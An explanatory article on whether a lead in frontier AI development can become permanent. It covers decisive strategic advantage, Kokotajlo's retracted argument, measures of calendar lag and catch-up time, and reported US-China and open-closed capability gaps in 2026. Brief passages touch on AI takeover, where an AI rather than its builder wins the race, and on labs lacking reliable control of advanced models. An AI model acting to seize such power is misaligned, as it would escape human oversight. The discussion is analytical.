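# Whether a Lead in Building More Capable AI Can Become Permanent, and What a Slightly Weaker Rival System Changes

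## What a lead in AI is, and the argument that it could last

In artificial intelligence (AI), a developer or country has a lead, and is called the leader, when its best system is more capable than anyone else's. The follower is whoever comes next, and the capability gap is the difference between their best systems at a given moment. Technological leads are common and often short, since competitors can hire the same people and buy the same machines. Some AI researchers and company executives expect AI to be different. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could build its own successor, so the developer with the best system would also have the best means of improving it and might stay ahead permanently. Others reply that a rival with a slightly weaker system has nearly the same means of improvement and will also use its system to build a better one.

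### How developers make a frontier model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, or software agents built on them. A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. In training, a program feeds the network examples, mostly text and code, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this across trillions of words. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds.

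AI progress comes from more computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, and larger or better datasets. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review, reports that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months, which is why only a few organisations can afford to try. Better algorithms reach the same result with less compute, so analysts often multiply the gains from compute and algorithms together and call the result "effective compute".

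Compute also matters after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes significant gains from techniques that let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. So besides training a larger model, a developer with more chips can run a given model for longer on a hard problem or run more copies of it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it.

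### What "more capable" means

Testers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, points out that each benchmark gives only a narrow picture of a model's abilities. A benchmark also stops separating the leading models once they all score close to 100%. To address these problems, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index currently includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

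The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a stronger one should score higher. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about a model's compute, release date or maker. It then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

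Because those two numbers are a convention, only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. The same difference can produce a small or large gain depending on the test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A rise from 145 to 150 on the index increases the expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

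A single scale also hides differences among a model's abilities. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models which excel in complex settings still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that tests can't be put in a single order of difficulty, because some are trivial for people and hard for models. It estimates four separate abilities instead. The argument that a lead could last depends on a few particular abilities, above all skill at AI research, and a developer could lead on the general index while trailing in that skill.

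*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, measured its gaps on Epoch AI's index and on two other scales, the Arena Elo ratings and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The results for two of its hypotheses had the same direction on all three scales, which gives some reassurance about the sign of a gap but not about its size.

### Whose lead, and over whom

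A lead in AI can mean that one company is ahead of another, that one country is ahead of another, or that closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access.

The three leads can differ widely on the same day. Suppose that two American companies stand at 160 and 158 on the Epoch index, the best Chinese company at 152 and the best open-weight model at 150. The leading company is then two points ahead of its nearest competitor, the United States is eight points ahead of China, and closed models are ten points ahead of open ones. A real ranking can show more than one of these leads. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for research and development in computer science, scored twelve AI agents on its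 own scale, adapted from Epoch AI's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first, followed by two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, came last. The gap between first and second place is Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and the gap between first place and the best Chinese entry is the United States' lead over China.

Which of these leads matters depends on which risk is the concern. Two companies in one country are subject to the same government, which could overrule either of them or make them share, but no such authority exists over countries. The gap between the leading models and open-weight models determines how soon a capability reaches anyone who can pay for the hardware, and no developer can recall a model once people have copied its weights.

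Public rankings also leave out the strongest models. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released. The main reason they gave is that researchers have not found a way to control the most advanced systems reliably. Some employees want future frontier models kept for internal use, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but part of the gap is already public, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI told Mills that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does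 not make it safe.

Some models stay inside the company because they were trained only as experiments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described one such model, "Model 2", in an August 2026 risk report and told the news site that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. Companies can also restrict a model's release rather than withhold it entirely. Anthropic issued a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners.

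An outsider who compares released models may therefore misjudge the real gap in either direction, depending on which company is holding back more. A company can also use a withheld model to help build the next one. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and other work.

### Where the argument came from

The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was writing about machines surpassing people, and the question of one builder getting ahead of the others came later.

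The argument that a lead in AI could last was at the centre of a 2008 blog debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a single project's AI to reach a point where it could keep improving itself, and thought the argument would hold even if the rise from there took two years. Hanson doubted that any one project could outgrow the world economy. He pictured such a project as a company, "UberTool", that keeps its self-improving tools to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries.

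The standard terms for this idea come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, explains superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. A "decisive strategic advantage" is superiority sufficient for complete world domination, a definition that a reader's comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) traces to page 78 of the book.

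Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive", chiefly for military reasons (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

By then, AI companies were also discussing the idea. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how a temporary lead could become durable. They also cite an investor pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

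### The argument in five premises

Amadori and colleagues call this argument the "dominance doctrine." As they describe it, automated AI research would produce an unbeatable lead in AI, which would lead to military superiority and then to lasting control. The argument depends on five premises.

1. **One developer gets ahead.** Its best system, released or not, is more capable than anyone else's in the abilities that count.
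2. **The lead holds or grows once AI does AI research.** Human researchers now limit the pace of progress. When AI systems take over most of their work, the pace comes to depend on how good those systems are, and the developer with the better system improves faster. In the strong form that Amadori and colleagues report, any gap can then only widen, so even a small lead at the moment of the changeover is enough. A weaker form needs only a gap that does not shrink.
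3. **Rivals cannot close the gap.** Putting their own weaker systems to work on AI research does not bring them level, and neither does copying the leader, whether by theft, by imitation or by training on the outputs of its models.
4. **The gap becomes large enough to overrule everyone else.** A higher score on an index is not yet power over anyone. The leader has to turn better AI into weapons, defences and industrial output that the rest of the world, even acting together, could not resist.
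5. **The leader can make the result last.** Amadori and colleagues describe the obvious method, which is to stop every other AI program by threat or by force. They add that it is unclear whether a state that won in this way would remain stable internally.

The conclusion needs all five. Someone who accepts only the first two expects a very successful company, while someone who accepts the first four but rejects the last expects a period of domination that ends. The argument also assumes that the developer stays in control of its own system. People who reject that assumption hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine", the view that the AI wins the race, rather than the company or state that built it.

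The "slightly weaker system" reply is an objection to premise 3. Its best-known basis is AI researcher Paul Christiano's claim, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is AI that is great at it. Applied to a race, this means that when the leader's system becomes an excellent AI researcher, the follower probably already has a passable one. According to the same post, a sudden rise in AI capability would give control of the process to whoever has the first AI that is great at improving itself, while a gradual rise would leave the outcome to the usual competition among governments and large companies.

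A second version of the reply is that premise 4 is false even if premise 3 is true. In this version, the follower never catches up, but its system can do the leader serious harm, so the leader has to bargain.

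## Leads counted in months and leads counted in capability

The argument's second premise is that a lead holds or grows once AI systems do most AI research. Whether a lead is growing can depend on whether it is measured in time or in capability. A leader can pull further ahead in capability every month while staying exactly six months ahead. Two developers can also stay the same distance apart in capability while the leader's head start shrinks from months to days. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since co-written forecasts for the AI Futures Project, published an argument in 2019 that conflated the two measures, and in 2021 he withdrew its central step.

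### Three measures of a lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a following country and distinguishes three quantities. F(t) is the leader's capability at time t, and B(t) is the follower's.

- The **capability gap** is, as before, F(t) − B(t).
- The **calendar lag** is the time since the leader was as capable as the follower is now. It is the number L for which F(t − L) = B(t).
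- The **catch-up time** is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It is the number T for which B(t + T) = F(t).

Suppose that both developers' capability rises by 12 units a year and that the leader is 6 units ahead. The leader was at the follower's present level six months ago, and the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months. The lead can be described equally well as six months or six units. These three measures agree only because both developers improve at the same constant rate.

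The capability gap also depends on the scale, unlike the two measures in time. If a quantity doubles every six months, as effective compute might, and the follower is six months behind, the gap in raw units also doubles every six months. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, the gap stays at one step. The calendar lag is six months on both scales because it depends only on when each developer passed a given level. Saying that the gap is widening therefore means little without specifying the scale.

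Economists met this problem earlier, when they compared richer and poorer groups. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, gives an example in which men's wages in 1976 were 37% higher than women's. Men had already earned the women's 1976 wage, in real terms, in 1969, so women were seven years behind. Sicherl called this the ex-post time distance, and it is the same thing as the calendar lag. His ex-ante time distance, the number of years women would need to reach men's present wage, is the catch-up time. If both quantities grow exponentially and R is the ratio of the higher to the lower, then

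calendar lag = ln R / (leader's growth rate)

catch-up time = ln R / (follower's growth rate)

A 37% wage difference and a seven-year lag imply wage growth of about 4.5% a year. If both groups' wages had grown at 9% instead, the same difference would have meant a lag of three and a half years. Faster growth for everybody shortens a lead measured in time but doesn't change the relative gap.

Sicherl gives a separate formula for how long the follower will take to catch up with a leader who keeps moving, which is ln R divided by the difference between the two growth rates. Neither measure in time provides that forecast. If women's wages grew at 5.5% a year and men's at 4.5%, women would reach men's present wage in under six years but would need more than 31 years to reach equality.

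### Why catch-up time can differ from the lag

In the example of the two developers, the follower keeps its pace when the leader stops. A real follower might slow down, because part of its progress comes from the leader's published results, products and leaked methods. Gan calls this part diffusion and, in the simplest version of his model, writes the follower's speed as

follower's speed = a + δG

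Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the gap starts to close, and diffusion weakens along with it until only the follower's own research is left. The catch-up time from an initial gap G₀ is then

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

The same two developers each advance one unit a month and are six units apart. If four fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, its own research contributes 0.2 units a month and δ is about 0.13. The formula then gives a catch-up time of 12 months, twice the calendar lag.

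Gan reasons in the opposite direction. He takes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), and infers that with a six-month lead, about 80% of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. Both inputs are judgments, so the 80% is only as reliable as they are. The AI Futures Project also relies on diffusion when it argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to train on and weaker algorithms to steal.

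Catch-up can also be quicker than the lag suggests. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind, receives nothing by diffusion and has as much compute as the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months, because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time. If it has only the research capacity that the leader had six months ago, it needs the full six months. A follower with a calendar lag of six months can therefore take 4.4, 6 or 12 months to catch up, depending on how it makes its progress. The catch-up time can even fall while the capability gap stays the same. This happens in Gan's model when both countries pause but keep installing chips.

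### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expected a soft takeoff, in which AI progress is continuous and spread across many projects. They thought no project could get decisively ahead, because the others would always be only slightly weaker and would combine against it. They often cited Paul Christiano, whom Kokotajlo had heard describe the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted that description for the sake of argument, but still put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

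Kokotajlo started from military history. He borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. As evidence, he said that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that fighter aircraft would be limited only by their ammunition in a battle against planes 30 years older. He wrote that he was no historian and called his case an argument by analogy.

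He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was decisive at the pace of the industrial era, a 3-year lead would be decisive at ten times that pace, and a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, would be decisive at a hundred times that pace. Leads of that length are common in technology.

That left the question of how one project could build or keep such a lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model. Each project discovers ideas at some rate, publishes or hoards each one, and can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose the world has 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 50 and the second project has hoarded 30. The leader can use 1,050 ideas, the second project 1,030 and everyone else 1,000. The rest of the world produces far more ideas than the leader, but the leader can use the published ones too, so it stays in front.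 It also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the second project, so the gap between them grows. Kokotajlo added that if a project's rate of discovery rose with the number of ideas it could use, the gap would grow even faster.

The model only works if a project can hoard its inventions for several years. Kokotajlo argued that making research 10 to 100 times faster would not make leaks and spying 10 to 100 times more frequent, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought that investors or governments could support a project that kept its inventions off the market, as Google's parent company had supported the AI company DeepMind through years of losses. England tried and failed to hoard its early industrial technology, but he thought a whole economy leaked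 far more than one company would.

He ended with a scenario in which the leader starts a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. The correct range is 5 to 50 years, since he assumed progress 10 to 100 times faster. A six-month lead reaches his own 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

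### The retraction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo identified a larger mistake in his earlier post on decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He rejected its claim that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years has a reasonable chance of surviving the first few years of the speed-up. He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas when he argued that it would grow, and in years when he argued that it would be decisive. Commenters had attacked the same claim in 2019, but by his account none of them had noticed this inconsistency.

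Suppose that the public stock grows by 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has. Rivals who rely on the public stock need three years to catch up. If everybody then becomes ten times as productive, the public stock grows by 1,000 ideas a year, and the leader's 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 ideas that nobody else has.

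Kokotajlo illustrated the point with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway. If the second car enters three seconds after the first, it passes every signpost three seconds after the first does. The distance between them grows even though the lead in time stays constant, because the cars cover more road in three seconds as they speed up. At an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the first car is about 14 metres ahead when the second one starts and about 77 metres ahead when the first car reaches 30 metres per second.

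The cars correspond to a world in which every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If each project's rate of discovery is proportional to the number of ideas it has, its stock of ideas grows exponentially. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100, and both stocks double every year. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800, so the lead has grown from 100 ideas to 800 but is still one year. Self-reinforcing progress alone therefore does not lengthen the lead measured in time, even when no ideas leak.

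When discoveries are shared, the lead in time gets shorter. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from publicly available ideas. In the car analogy, nine tenths of the first car's acceleration now comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the distance between them grows slightly while the time between them shrinks dramatically. He concluded that a leader responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through a soft takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

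Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. He also guessed that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. He reported that Christiano had agreed that a major power, as opposed to a company, could pull ahead and easily win a war.

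One reader replied that they thought the correction changed only minor parts of the argument and not its conclusion. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive lead, but said his reasoning now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the more a general speed-up erodes the lead.

Another reader asked whether leaks and spying, which depend on people, would speed up as much as technology does. If they lag, a leader can hoard more ideas before any given secret gets out. Kokotajlo accepted this as a real factor, said it was unclear whether it could outweigh the erosion, and thought a decisive lead was at least more likely this time than in earlier accelerations. A third exchange was about ideas becoming harder to find as a field matures. Progress might then come in bursts, with different projects ahead in different abilities,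 and a project might gain an overwhelming advantage in one important ability without leading in general.

Kokotajlo was asked whether the power to overrule others always depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in years. He answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky", because it tied power to years of lead and then let the number of years required shrink. A worked example can show whether the choice between ideas and years matters.

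### Three ways a six-month lead can change

Two developers again each gain 12 units a year, and the leader is 6 units ahead. If we ignore diffusion for now, the catch-up time is also six months.

**In case A, both developers follow the same accelerating path, six months apart.** Each speeds up when its own systems become good enough to help with research. Suppose the pace climbs steadily from 12 to 120 units a year over two years and then stays there. When the leader first reaches 120 units a year, it is about 53 units ahead, and six months later it is 60 units ahead. The follower remains six months behind throughout. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a similar pattern for national economies, in which accelerating growth keeps widening an initial lead.

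**Case B: shared tools speed both up tenfold.** Both developers go from 12 to 120 units a year on the same day, for instance because both can rent the same AI research assistant. The gap stays at 6 units, but the follower now needs only 6/120 of a year, about 18 days, to reach the leader's present level. The calendar lag takes 18 days to fall to the same figure, because until then the follower is still at levels the leader reached before the speedup.

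**In Case C, only the leader speeds up.** The leader doubles its pace to 24 units a year for one year, and the follower stays at 12. If the follower starts at 0 and the leader at 6, they end the year at 12 and 30, a gap of 18 units. The leader passed 12 units three months into the year, so the calendar lag is nine months. The follower needs 18 months to cover 18 units at its own pace.

| | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
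|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 units | 6 months | 6 months |
| A: same accelerating path, six months apart | approaches 60 units | 6 months | 6 months |
| B: shared tools speed both up tenfold | 6 units | about 18 days | about 18 days |
| C: only the leader doubles its pace, for a year | 18 units | 9 months | 18 months |

In Case A, the capability gap is growing but the calendar lag is not. In Case B, the capability gap is constant and the calendar lag has almost vanished. The lead grows on all three measures only in Case C.

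At 12 units a year, Kokotajlo's threshold of 30 years of progress is 360 units, a gap assumed here to be decisive at any pace. A developer with a three-year lead starts 36 units ahead. If both developers follow the same path three years apart and the pace reaches ten times the original, the gap grows to 360 units and the 2019 argument succeeds. If a shared tool speeds both up tenfold, the gap stays at 36 units, a tenth of the threshold. Counting in years gives the same result for the shared tool, because the required lead falls from 30 years to 3 and the actual lead falls from 3 years to 0.3. The commenter's question about ideas and years therefore doesn't change the verdict, as long as the lead and the threshold are measured in the same unit. The 2019 post's argument failed because it reduced the threshold to account for the speed-up but left the lead in years unchanged.

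Diffusion changes Case C considerably. Suppose again that four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, and use Gan's formula for the follower's speed. When the leader doubles its pace, the wider gap gives the follower more to absorb, so the follower speeds up too. After a year the gap is about 12 units instead of 18, and the calendar lag is still six months. If the leader kept the doubled pace indefinitely, the gap would level off at 13.5 units. But the catch-up time rises to about 16 months, because a follower that depends so heavily on the leader would slow sharply if the leader stopped.

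### What decides between the cases

The outcome depends largely on how much of the leader's progress stays private. If Kokotajlo's 10% is applied to the example, both developers share a tenfold speed-up, but a tenth of the leader's progress never reaches the follower. The leader then gains 120 units a year and the follower 108, assuming the follower makes no private discoveries of its own. After one year the gap has tripled to 18 units, but the calendar lag is under two months. At this pace, the leader would need four and a half years to be six months ahead again.

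If 30% stays private, the lag returns to six months after a year and a half. This is one way to read Kokotajlo's guess that a company with 30% of the relevant research would probably have enough. Read this way, the guess depends on speed, because the gap takes almost ten years to reach 360 units at ten times the original pace and about one year at a hundred times.

The outcome also depends on whether the speed-up reaches both developers at once. A leader that sells access to its best research model gives its rivals much of the benefit immediately, which brings the race closer to Case B. If the leader keeps the model for its own staff, as Anthropic does with some of its models, the follower has to wait until its own systems are as good, and the race looks more like Case A. The follower may also be unable to use the leader's discoveries as fast as the leader makes them, even when they are public.

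Kokotajlo and the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson debated this last possibility in the 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that copying happens at human speed, so even if one country's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere still need the usual months or years to take a new product apart and reproduce it. By then it is obsolete. Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, because people copying a product have a finished example to work from, which its inventors lacked.

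Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed because Davidson imagined that the leader and the follower had similarly capable AI systems, while Kokotajlo imagined that only the leader did. Kokotajlo agreed that if other countries had comparable systems, copying might speed up almost as much as progress.

They then considered a follower whose AI systems are six months behind. Kokotajlo cited *AI 2027*, a scenario he had co-written. In that scenario, when AI makes the leader's algorithmic progress 100 times faster, a project six months behind does not yet have systems at the level of the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario amounts to about six orders of magnitude in effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capably. He accepted that a country relying on the weaker systems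 could plausibly be too slow to catch up by copying.

Both men were reasoning from a scenario that Kokotajlo called an "extremely unconfident best guess". If AI progress accelerated more slowly, the same six-month lead would be a much smaller gap in capability. Davidson also pointed out that the follower would not have to use the weaker systems. If two American projects were nearly level, or if several companies sold access to the leading model, competition could let German firms use the same AI as their American rivals. A single American project with no close competitor would have a strong incentive to stop German firms from using its model to copy its technology.

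## How far ahead the leaders are, and how much computing power explains

In October 2026 no American company had a clear lead over the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The larger gaps are between American and Chinese models, and between closed and open-weight ones.

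### The measured gaps

Most published figures give the lag between released models in calendar time. Epoch AI uses its general index to calculate how far Chinese models trail American ones and how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports results from its own cybersecurity tests.

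The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is that institute's American counterpart. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical method resembles Epoch's, except that it estimates a difficulty for each task and has no slopes. It gives the five fields equal weight. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI.

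In September 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to ratings on a different scale, as Tom's Hardware describes in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The ratings come from the research group METR, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need.

| Follower and leader | Tests | Measured by | Calendar lag |
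|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | General index | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | General index | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | Five fields | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | General and cybersecurity | CAISI | 6 months in general, 4 in cybersecurity |
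| Open-weight and closed models, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cybersecurity | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

A larger figure of up to nine months, published in November, is a projection. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* started from a gap of three to six months and argued that it could grow to nine because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. The article also gives current scores on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of the difference is due to a change Artificial Analysis made to its set of tests a few weeks earlier.

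### Why the figures differ

Some of the estimates cover different periods or different groups. Epoch's seven-month average goes back to 2023 and includes a gap of 14 months, while its four-month average covers only 2026. The best open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and a few American companies publish open ones. Some open-weight models also need more hardware than most people have. Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, and the best open model on Mozilla's chart that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below the top score.

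The choice of tests matters more. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, and eight months behind on CAISI's tests. It came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics. But it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles, also private.

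CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results, but it is part of the American government, and The Decoder remarked that it probably has a political agenda. Still, its finding fits one from outside government. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because a developer can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can end up in the training text by accident.

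Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret than gaps in months, because near the top of an easy test a five-point difference can represent one month of progress or twelve. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla's average gap between closed and open models fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then rose to 3.3 points. Yet Epoch has not found Chinese models less than four months behind at any time since 2023.

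The gap between the scores widens again on harder tests. In November the testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder of the two scenarios, where the attacker had to pass through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21.

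A lag measured in months is imprecise because companies release models at irregular intervals. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight months behind. The statistical uncertainty is even larger, because Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

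The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured from. In late October, Mantell and Stewart wrote that the best open-weight model was as good at cybersecurity as the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If they were counting back from October, those closed models date from about April. Z.ai released the open-weight model, GLM-5.3, in August, so it would have been roughly four months behind at release.

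All of these figures leave out unreleased models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add a month to the real lag.

The argument that a lead will last depends more on whether the gap is growing or shrinking than on its size, and the measurements of this conflict. UK AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since shrunk. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. But CAISI's trend lines for American and Chinese models are moving apart, according to The Decoder, and Epoch's average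 lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four. When scaling01 extended the trends on two indices, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on Epoch's. The evidence up to late 2026 does not establish that the lead, measured in months, is growing or that it is about to disappear.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat both at building web pages in tests by the ranking site Arena. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise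 Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. The 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published leaned the same way. They included no tests of cybersecurity or very long documents, and little difficult mathematics. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3's early results gave it a score of about 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

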